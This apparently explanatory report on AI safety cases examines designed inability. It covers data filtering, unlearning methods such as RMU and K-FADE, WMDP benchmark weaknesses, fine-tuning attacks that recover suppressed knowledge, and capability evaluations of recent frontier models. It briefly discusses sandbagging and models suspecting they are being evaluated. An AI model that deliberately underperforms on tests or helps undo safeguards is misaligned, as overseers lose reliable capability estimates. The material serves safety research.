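# How long designed inability lasts: data filtering, unlearning and testing as models grow, are fine-tuned and are replaced

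## What it means for a model to lack a dangerous capability

Before releasing an AI model, a developer may have to show that the model will not help anyone do something catastrophic, such as build a biological weapon. One way is to argue that the model lacks the capability to help. A model may lack it only because it is weak, or by design, because the developer kept certain text out of the training data or removed certain knowledge from the model afterwards. In either case, an inability present at release can end as developers build larger models that reason better, outsiders retrain the models they can download, and each model is eventually replaced.

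### How a model comes to know things

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, the billions of numbers that set the strength of the network's connections, store what it has learned. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the model's predictions.

A model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, in which the developer trains it on an immense collection of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Some developers add a shorter stage, called annealing or midtraining, that uses a larger share of scientific and instructional text. In post-training, the developer makes the resulting base model usable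 by training it further on examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that human raters or automatic checks approve. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen dataset, and it usually costs a tiny fraction as much as pretraining.

Who can fine-tune a model depends on access to its weights. With a closed-weight model, users send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor the requests, block some of them, or withdraw the model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed-weight model this way, without giving them the weights. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can run it without any external filters.

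### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. British regulators and companies have long used them in other industries. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI and distinguishes four kinds of argument. A developer can claim that the model cannot cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards around it prevent one (control), that it behaves well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers rate it as safe (deference).

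Clymer and colleagues give an example of an inability argument. The developer wants to rule out terrorists developing a bioweapon with a chatbot's help. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, suggests that the terrorists would likely ask the chatbot for a detailed recipe. Testing for the recipe itself would be dangerous, so the developer chooses a harmless substitute, such as scoring above 50% on a set of questions related to bioweapons. The developer then fine-tunes the model to do as well as it can on such questions, and the model still does not reach that score. The argument holds if fine-tuning brings out everything the model can do, if failure on the questions implies failure on the recipe, if the red team has not overlooked a better strategy, and if all this stays true for the whole deployment window, the period that the safety case covers. Clymer and colleagues also require the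 inability to hold even if someone publishes the weights and removes every restriction.

They rate such arguments as practical and potentially strong, but poor at scaling, because a system that could do half of all cognitive work by economic value would probably have some dangerous capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise expects early safety cases to rely on inability and later ones to need something else, and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects the same for manipulation. These forecasts fit models that are safe because they are generally weak. Designed inability is an attempt to avoid this problem by building a model that is generally strong but lacks one particular dangerous capability.

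### Three routes to the same claim

A model that fails an evaluator's test shows what may be called tested inability. The failure alone doesn't show its cause. The model may lack the knowledge, the evaluator may have prompted it badly, or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

Designed inability has a known cause, such as data filtering or unlearning. In data filtering, the developer removes documents or individual tokens about a topic before the model learns from them. In unlearning, the developer changes the weights of a model that has already learned the material so that it no longer shows the knowledge. For both methods, the developer must distinguish the forget domain, which is the subject the model should not know, from the retain domain, which is everything it should still know.

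Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) compare data filtering with unlearning in *Position*, a paper on capability control. Filtering requires finding nearly every document that gives rise to the capability, and if the filter misses too many, the developer has to pay for another training run. Unlearning can often work from an incomplete sample of the unwanted material, but it may only suppress the capability, leaving traces in the weights even though the model no longer displays it. Suppression is much weaker evidence of inability than removal.

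Researchers also disagree somewhat about where unlearning belongs in a safety case. Clymer and colleagues list it as a control measure, in which the developer erases the knowledge and keeps verifying that the model has not reacquired it. Control arguments assume that the weights are secure, so they don't apply to open-weight models. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of data filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead view resistance to many kinds of tampering as evidence that a model lacks the capability altogether, which would support an inability argument.

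### Knowledge, skill and propensity

"Capability" covers three things that respond differently to training. Knowledge consists of facts and protocols, such as which cell line a virus grows in. Skill is the ability to carry out tasks, such as planning an experiment, working out why it failed, or writing code that runs. Propensity is whether a model that could answer a harmful request does so.

The most common safeguard is training a model to refuse, which changes its propensity to help with dangerous requests. Attackers get past it with jailbreaks, prompts worded so that the model complies anyway. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that a model is better protected if it lacks the dangerous knowledge, because even when jailbroken it cannot supply facts it does not have.

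Filtering results so far mostly concern knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that deleting documents leaves a gap in a model's scientific and engineering knowledge because such facts are precise and come from a small subset of the training documents. In their view, toxic language or readiness to go along with a bad request needs no precise facts and can arise from almost any text. They proposed this because two other groups had filtered training data for toxic and harmful content and got models that were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones.

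Knowledge and skill overlap more than the definitions suggest. The biology questions that Li and colleagues collected cover some tacit knowledge, such as what a person needs to troubleshoot a laboratory experiment. Many of their cybersecurity questions require reasoning about code, which is closer to skill. A model can learn much of that from ordinary programming text, which few developers would want to filter out. So a good result for filtering in virology is only weak evidence that filtering would work for hacking.

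### What durability means

An inability can wear out along three axes, and an inability that is solid on one may be fragile on another.

Scale here means larger models, more training compute and better reasoning. Many recent models reason by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their results on hard problems. A stronger model might learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter missed. It might also infer missing facts from adjacent knowledge, which is permitted knowledge closely related to the forget domain. For example, general virology is adjacent to the enhancement of pathogens.

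Researchers have run most of their attacks by fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training by someone who wants to restore or add the withheld capability. Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning or other modification needed to undo a safeguard. Researchers usually report it in training steps (one step is one update of the weights on a batch of text) or in tokens. Recovery cost is a broader measure that counts the data, tokens, compute or money needed to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier findings that ordinary fine-tuning for innocent purposes can also undo safeguards. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that keeps training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers steps in weapons development that it could not have produced before.

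When a developer replaces a model by pretraining a new one from scratch, the new model starts from new weights and usually trains on a newer and larger collection of text. Edits to the old weights do not carry over automatically, and the developer has to filter the new data again. However, distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model, can pass one model's knowledge or ignorance to another.

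### Proxies, and what WMDP-Bio measures

Nobody can responsibly publish a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, since the answer key would be a guide to building one. Researchers therefore use proxy benchmarks, harmless tests that stand in for the dangerous capability. Some choose a benign subject, such as medicine, and treat it as if it were dangerous. The most widely used proxy, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), is closer to the dangerous capability. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost Li and colleagues over $200,000 to develop.

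The benchmark's questions test knowledge that is a precursor, neighbor or component of hazardous knowledge. For example, research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to creating new ones, and questions about a cyberweapon's components (a payload, a trigger, a means of infection) can be fairly harmless. Experts flagged questions they thought too sensitive, and the team removed them, then used 122 of the removed biology questions as a private check. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track knowledge of more sensitive facts, but it is no evidence about the ability to build anything, because the private questions test knowledge too.

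According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. An inability argument can still use these scores, because it needs only the low ones to be informative. However, a low score alone cannot show whether knowledge is missing or suppressed, and Siddiqui and colleagues note that current benchmarks often miss capabilities that fine-tuning or a jailbreak would bring back.

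Models can answer many questions in the biology part, WMDP-Bio, from the options alone. Each question has four options, so guessing at random gives 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gives 46%. They also showed three language models only the options, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. At least one of these models probably hadn't memorized the answers, because its training data reportedly ended before the benchmark came out.

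Models can guess some answers from the options alone, which matters for reading almost every result in the field. The unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained for comparison scored 53% on the full set, only seven points more than always picking the longest option, which requires no knowledge of biology. They dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed from the options alone, and on the remaining 868, the "robust subset", the unfiltered model scored 43%. They also built a cloze version from 1,076 suitable questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, corrects for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Scores on these three versions are not interchangeable. A fall toward 25% is stronger evidence of missing knowledge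 on the robust subset or the cloze version than on the full set.

Even with these repairs, WMDP-Bio does not test skill. O'Brien and colleagues say it measures factual knowledge, while real biological risk may also depend on reading images or using tools over many steps. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper on a new unlearning method, still uses accuracy on WMDP-Bio as a measure of forgetting.

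### Loss as a measure of capability

The other common yardstick needs no questions. Researchers take text that the model has not seen in training and measure how well the model predicts it. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, and one that gives each a tenth has a loss of about 2.30. Lower is better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which treats medicine as the forget domain, reports loss on medical text and on text from the retain domain, next to multiple-choice and free-response tests. A successful filter raises the loss on medical text and leaves the other where it was.

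Measuring loss involves no answer options that a model could exploit, and loss changes smoothly as models grow, so it is well suited to studying the effects of scale. It also provides a convenient unit called the compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on the forget domain. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered one trained with a hundredth of the compute, the slowdown is 100.

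Loss is a limited measure of what a model knows because it is an average over tokens. Most tokens in a virology paper are ordinary English, so a model could have or lack a few decisive facts with hardly any effect on its loss. No one knows, either, how high the loss must be for a model to be useless to an attacker.

### Where the positions part

Some evaluators would rely on testing, repeated whenever the model or the software around it changes. Li and colleagues would remove hazardous knowledge after training, which a provider can do before serving the model to the public. O'Brien and colleagues would filter it out of the training data, on the hypothesis that knowledge a model never learned is much harder for an attacker to bring out. Another view is that missing knowledge does not constrain a capable model. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a large model may reconstruct a removed capability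 from benign facts and general reasoning, though they still think removal is worthwhile because it makes the attacker's task harder. These positions disagree about how much effort it takes to recover the missing capability, whether the capability gap widens or closes as models grow, how far reasoning from adjacent knowledge can fill it, and whether any of the inability carries over to the next generation of models.

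## Inability found by testing, and why the finding expires

The most direct way to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability is to test for it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls inability the simplest and best understood kind of safety argument, and says developers were largely relying on it at the time.

Testing has advantages over designed inability. It examines the finished model, whereas a filter or an unlearning method is only evidence about how the developer made it. A good enough test would reveal a capability even if a filter had missed a thousand documents or the model had worked out the missing facts from permitted ones. Testers also don't need access to the training data, so outsiders can test the model. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release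 in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Tests can cover skills as well as facts. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether an AI system could support itself on the internet and build up money by checking whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. No developer could rule out this ability by deleting training documents, because the skill draws on too much ordinary text.

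### From a threat to a conclusion

The template by Goemans and colleagues covers cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim down until each part is specific enough to test.

The developer begins with threat models, each combining an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. The template focuses on the easiest threat models, because an AI model that cannot help with those attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

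Goemans and colleagues next use capture-the-flag challenges as proxy tasks. In these, the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters, and a computer can grade the result by checking whether the solver found it. One set of challenges tests whether the model can find weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them. To judge from a score whether the model would be useful to an attacker, the evaluators need baselines, ideally from experiments in which non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges without the model.

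The evaluators then test the model, either by letting it work on its own as an agent or by running a human uplift experiment, in which people attempt the tasks with the model's help. Uplift experiments resemble the threat more closely, but they are expensive, and the participants may not try as hard as a real attacker. Agent tests matter because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than a person chatting with the model. If no setup brings the non-expert up to the apprentice's level on either set, the developer concludes that this threat model poses no unacceptable risk.

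Goemans and colleagues list ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on. Scores on separate tasks may not show what the model can do when it combines them. The tests also cover only known kinds of attack. For new kinds, the template relies on monitoring after release and on an emergency plan to take the model offline, which would not work for an open-weight model.

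### Why evaluators fine-tune the model they test

One success proves that a model has a capability, but a failure may only reflect poor prompts, a habit of refusing, or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

Fine-tuning makes these explanations less plausible. Clymer and colleagues suggest that red-teamers carry out the proxy tasks themselves, record what they did, and train the model on the recordings. A model that still fails after this training probably cannot do the task, at least not in the way the examples show. They consider this method, supervised fine-tuning, the gold standard for inability arguments. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because that method rewards the model's own successful attempts, and a model that never happens to succeed gets no reward to learn from.

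A model that passes after fine-tuning may have already had the ability or may have just learned it, so the test is conservative. The difference hardly matters for an inability argument, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model could teach it the same thing.

Training a model on examples of a task to test whether it can do the task can also miss an ability the model has. Clymer and colleagues note that the model might succeed by a different strategy from the one in the examples, that the examples might be too few or too similar, that the training might go wrong, and that a very advanced model might resist it. Goemans and colleagues add that a hostile state could have better training material than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities. This problem is probably worse in biology, where few people could responsibly write demonstrations of the dangerous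 task.

Fine-tuning is one part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues also want evaluators to improve the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and add scaffolding, which is software that organizes a model's work into steps. Under the most demanding standard, evaluators repeat this until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little improvement. They may need to do less if the threat model assumes unskilled attackers.

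### The safety margin

Clymer and colleagues compare an inability argument to the claim that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. Infants grow up, and a model can also become more capable after its tests as users write better scaffolding or train it further, so a developer needs a safety margin.

Let $s$ be the best score that evaluators can get from the model on a proxy task. Let $T$ be the lowest score at which the task no longer rules out the harm, and let $g$ be the largest gain that anyone could get from the same model before the next review. The claim holds for the whole period only if

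$$s + g < T.$$

The margin, $T - s$, has to be larger than $g$. Evaluators can measure $s$ and estimate $T$ from baselines, but they have to forecast $g$.

Clymer and colleagues would show the margin by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails even these is further from danger than one that fails only the full version. *Safety cases for frontier AI* offers an illustrative forecast of $g$. Its sample safety case allows for one year of expected improvements in scaffolding and prompting, plus additional training using on the order of 10% of pretraining compute. Once either allowance runs out, the developer has to write a new safety case. This could work for a closed-weight model, but outsiders can keep improving an open-weight model for as long as copies exist, so its developer would have to forecast $g$ without an end date.

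### Biology: a lapsed claim and a standing one

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds and requires stronger protections for any model that reaches one. The threshold at issue in 2025 was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as "sufficiently far below" this threshold, though it had improved on some proxy tasks for biological weapons.

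In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make that claim about its next flagship, Claude Opus 4. The model did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for the stronger protections, and it released the model with them while it continued the evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not come near the threshold.

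Anthropic applied stronger protections to Opus 4 without having shown that the model was dangerous. It explained at the launch that its policy also applies these protections when it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave the same reason in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was too close to rule the risk out. An inability claim can therefore lapse because the developer can no longer verify that the model is far enough below the threshold.

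OpenAI took a similar step two months later. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, introduced a model that could browse the web and run code. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. OpenAI then applied the same precaution to gpt-5-thinking.

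In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model had "CB-1" capabilities, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. The wording differs somewhat from the 2025 threshold, but the kind of attacker is the same. About 16 months had passed since Anthropic said it could not rule out this level of capability.

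Anthropic still claims inability at a higher threshold, CB-2, which a model reaches if it can functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same conclusion about that model, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a recent change to the threshold for novel weapons, so anyone comparing these findings with earlier ones has to check that they refer to the same threshold.

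Anthropic announced one further release, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked on research scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

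The low feasibility scores are decent evidence for Anthropic's conclusion. thezvi agrees with the conclusion but objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what result would have changed it. The estimate of working days rose by almost 80% in seven weeks, and outsiders cannot tell how much margin remains without a published value of $T$. He also doubts that the method would catch a decisive jump in advance.

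### Cyber: a faster record

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network called a cyber range, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and in 6 of 10 in May. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement, since chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction almost one time in five. The change from averaging half the steps to sometimes finishing the attack is much more informative. Before Mythos Preview finished the attack, a developer could have pointed to the range as evidence that models could not carry out a long attack alone.

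OpenAI's classifications changed nearly as quickly. It first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026, and in September it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the next level up. A claim made in February that its models were below Critical would have been out of date about seven months later.

Anthropic still makes a narrower claim about cyber. It saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. That leaves open how much the model could help with known kinds of attack, which the template by Goemans and colleagues was meant to rule out. For those, Anthropic relies on safeguards, which makes its case a control argument in the terms of Clymer and colleagues. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations and offers the public the same model under the name Fable 5.2, with classifiers that block penetration testing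 and exploit writing.

### Successors, elicitation and saturated tests

The simplest reason a finding expires is that a more capable model succeeds the one tested. The finding about Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not apply to Opus 4, so Anthropic had to test again, although the new release did not make the earlier finding false. Findings about a company's strongest model can go out of date within weeks. On 1 September Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. On 22 September it reported that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the new system card.

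Better elicitation is more troubling because it can overturn a finding about a model whose weights have not changed. Either the evaluators missed something the model could already do, or someone has since built better tools for it. Clymer and colleagues cite chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in writing, as an advance in elicitation. In practice, new weights and better elicitation can arrive together. OpenAI's agent was a new model in the same family as its earlier o3, but it also combined a browser, a terminal and research abilities from other products, so its High rating cannot be attributed to the weights alone.

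A test can also saturate, which means models score too high for it to separate them. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Those scores leave little room to measure further progress. In real use, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1. A saturated test cannot support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, though it does not prove that the model is dangerous either. The developer then has to build a harder test or give up the claim.

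A finding of inability could be wrong from the start if the model was sandbagging, or deliberately failing the test. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. The 5.2 models said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic said this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. A model that suspects a test may still try to pass it, but the suspicion removes one reason for taking a failure at face value. Goemans and colleagues expect fine-tuning to expose most sandbagging, because a model could not get around fine-tuning without a sudden jump in capability.

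### Retesting

*Safety cases for frontier AI* recommends updating a safety case at regular intervals, after events such as a new jailbreak or a significant improvement to a deployed model, or both. It gives two years as an example of how long a case might stay valid. Clymer and colleagues want outside auditors to keep checking and to revoke a model's certification if new evidence undermines the case.

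Anthropic has recently assessed new models more often than any of these schedules call for. It published assessments of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks, well inside a one-year allowance for better scaffolding. Testing each release covers successors, but it does much less to detect abilities that better elicitation could bring out in models already in use. Detecting those would require retesting the older models too.

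Frequent testing has not made the results more definite. Anthropic said in 2025 that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it, and the company released Opus 4 for sale before it had settled the question for that model. A developer who releases a new model every few weeks has little time to resolve a close case. Anthropic added protections early, which is sensible for a closed-weight model, but a developer planning to publish the weights could not rely on them.

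Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI safety cases too often amount to the developer having found no problem at deployment. They work from the tradition of safety engineering, where an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a test record without crashes is only part of the evidence. They name changes to pretraining that limit chemical and biological capabilities as one of the earlier decisions a safety case should include. Designed inability could supply that kind of evidence if the developer can state what it removed from each model and how it checked that the removal worked.

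## Removing knowledge after training

A developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model can still try to remove it through unlearning, though it is too late to filter it out of the training data.

The main argument for unlearning is that it takes far less compute than pretraining a new model. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, suppressed biology and cybersecurity knowledge in a seven-billion-parameter model with only eight large update steps on a single GPU. Unlearning can also work with a small sample of the unwanted material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, suppressed a capability almost completely with labeled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

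Li and colleagues add that the developer can keep both versions of the model, serving the unlearned one to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. A developer that had filtered its training data would need a second training run to offer both. If a company lets customers fine-tune its model, it can also unlearn the topic again in each customized copy before serving it, whereas filtering the pretraining data cannot remove what a customer teaches the model later.

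Early tests of unlearning against jailbreak prompts were encouraging. Li and colleagues ran an automated jailbreak search on a 34-billion-parameter model before and after unlearning, with one biology and one cybersecurity question. The original model gave answers in under 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one GPU. Two questions provide little evidence, but the team also trained simple classifiers to identify the right answers from the unlearned model's internal activity, and these did only slightly better than chance.

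### How RMU works

The best-known method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), comes from the same WMDP project. It acts on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. The developer picks one layer and a random direction $u$, which stays fixed. Training then alternates between two kinds of text.

On text from the forget domain, RMU pushes the activations at the chosen layer toward a fixed multiple of $u$. Since $u$ is random, it carries no information about the text, and the later layers receive noise where they used to receive, say, a representation of a virus. On text from the retain domain, RMU penalizes any departure from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The full objective, which training makes as small as possible, is

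$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f} \sum_{t \in x} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r} \sum_{t \in x} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain texts, $h(t)$ is the current activation for token $t$, $h_0(t)$ is the frozen model's activation, $c$ sets how far to push, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight to give to preserving the rest.

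The first version of the WMDP paper used a more specific direction, the difference between the model's activations when told it was a novice and when told it was an expert. Li and colleagues found it was enough to measure the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it, leaving the other layers unchanged.

RMU does well on ordinary tests. McKinney and colleagues found that the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, scored 30.4% on WMDP-Bio, down from 64.3% and close to the 25% expected from guessing. It lost less than one point on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The unintended losses are concentrated in subjects close to the forget domain. When Li and colleagues used the earlier version of the method, the model kept most of its college biology but lost much of its introductory virology. They used Wikipedia articles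 as the retain text because text closer to the forget domain tended to teach the model the removed material again.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou et al., 2024) introduced a closely related method called circuit breaking. It also keeps activations on harmless text near their original values. On harmful text, it penalizes any similarity between the new activations and the original ones until the two are at right angles, rather than pushing the activations toward a fixed target. Zou and colleagues designed it to interrupt a model in the middle of a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, but a developer can apply the same objective to a subject such as virology.

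### The record under fine-tuning

The original RMU paper reported that fine-tuning on the entire forget set could bring the hazardous knowledge back. That result is hard to interpret because the fine-tuning could have taught the model the knowledge again rather than recovered what remained after unlearning.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, avoided this problem by also training unlearned models on 5 to 1,000 examples of text largely unrelated to the targeted knowledge, including Wikipedia articles. About ten examples were enough to recover most of what RMU had suppressed. A model can't learn virology from ten unrelated passages, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

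Deeb and Roger proposed a more systematic test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). Xiao, Xu and colleagues describe and reuse it in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). The tester splits the facts into two groups, T and V, that share as little information as possible, and applies the unlearning method to both. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on T alone, and the tester measures the model's accuracy on V.

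Suppose the facts are the years when various events happened. The dates in T reveal almost nothing about the dates in V, so a model that had lost both groups would relearn T from fine-tuning on it and still guess at V. If accuracy on V rises anyway, the fine-tuning has uncovered knowledge that unlearning had only hidden. A test that trains and scores the model on the same facts can't distinguish relearning from recovering hidden knowledge, because the score would rise in both cases.

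This reasoning requires that T and V not overlap. Otherwise, training on T teaches part of V, so Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates from the WMDP questions. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions could also teach a model to guess better, for instance by picking the longest option. Xiao and colleagues reduce that risk by training on short factual statements and using the questions only for scoring.

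Deeb and Roger recovered about 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. Xiao and colleagues got a similar result for RMU when they ran the test on dates. Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.4% before unlearning and 33.0% after. Fine-tuning on T then raised its accuracy on the held-out events in V to 64.3%.

In 2025, Che, Casper and colleagues tested a wider set of unlearning methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* and found that they could undo the best of them within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Researchers have since built methods specifically to survive such attacks, but the experiments established that a low score after unlearning is very weak evidence of what an attacker with the weights would find.

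### Why the knowledge comes back

Jain and colleagues had offered an explanation in 2023, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They fine-tuned small models on artificial tasks simple enough that they could inspect what changed inside the models. Fine-tuning usually added a small transformation, which they called a wrapper, on top of the underlying capability and rarely altered the capability itself. The wrapper changed whether the capability showed up in the output. A little more fine-tuning on a related task removed the wrapper, and the capability worked again.

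The account fits RMU well, because RMU's objective rewards scrambled activations at one layer and has no term for erasing what the other layers store. Scrambling changes the network only slightly, so training achieves it quickly, and an attacker can reverse it just as quickly with further training.

Lee and colleagues ran what is probably the cleanest experiment on this question. They pretrained a small, 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, with Korean as the "forget domain", the knowledge to be removed. They also trained an "oracle", a model of the same design, on English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by behavior alone, the unlearning was perfect. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned the language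 much faster than the oracle learned it. They got the same result with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the forget domain.

An unlearning method that only adjusts outputs can at best copy the oracle exactly. The experiment therefore counts against all such methods, however good their training objective. It also counts against certifying removal by questioning the model, since questioning could not have distinguished these two models.

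Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, describe a similar mechanism at the level of individual weights. In their account, unlearning leaves the weights that produce a dangerous answer mostly intact and turns other weights, which had played no part in producing it, into suppressors. Later fine-tuning, even on harmless text, disturbs the suppressors first.

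### Unlearning methods in 2026

McKinney and colleagues' method, K-FADE, is mainly an attempt to do less collateral damage. A normal unlearning step follows the gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_F$, the direction in weight space that most quickly makes the forget text less probable. K-FADE corrects that direction with a matrix $G$, which measures how strongly each change to the weights would alter the model's outputs on the retain text:

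$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\, G^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}_F .$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ makes the step smaller in directions that would disturb retained behavior and larger in others. The exact matrix would have billions of rows and columns, so the method uses a compact approximation.

K-FADE lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 30.1%, about the same as RMU, and changed the model's answers to everyday instructions roughly 40% less than RMU did. But 200 steps of fine-tuning on batches of eight passages restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia completely restored the RMU model and had less effect on the K-FADE model, but fine-tuning on harmless biology papers was enough to undo K-FADE's removal. McKinney and colleagues state that the method does not defend open-weight models.

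They do offer something to developers who keep the weights. The difference between the weights after and before unlearning is itself a list of numbers, which a developer can save and add to a later version of the model:

$$\theta_{\text{served}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Adding the saved update takes almost no computation. It lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy again even in models that McKinney and colleagues had fine-tuned directly on the forget set, and it worked much better with K-FADE's update than with RMU's. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could apply it to every customized model before the customer uses it. It restored only part of the unlearning effect, though, so the company would still have to test the result. The saved update is also specific to one set of weights and models derived from them, and there is no reason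 to expect it to help in a model pretrained from scratch.

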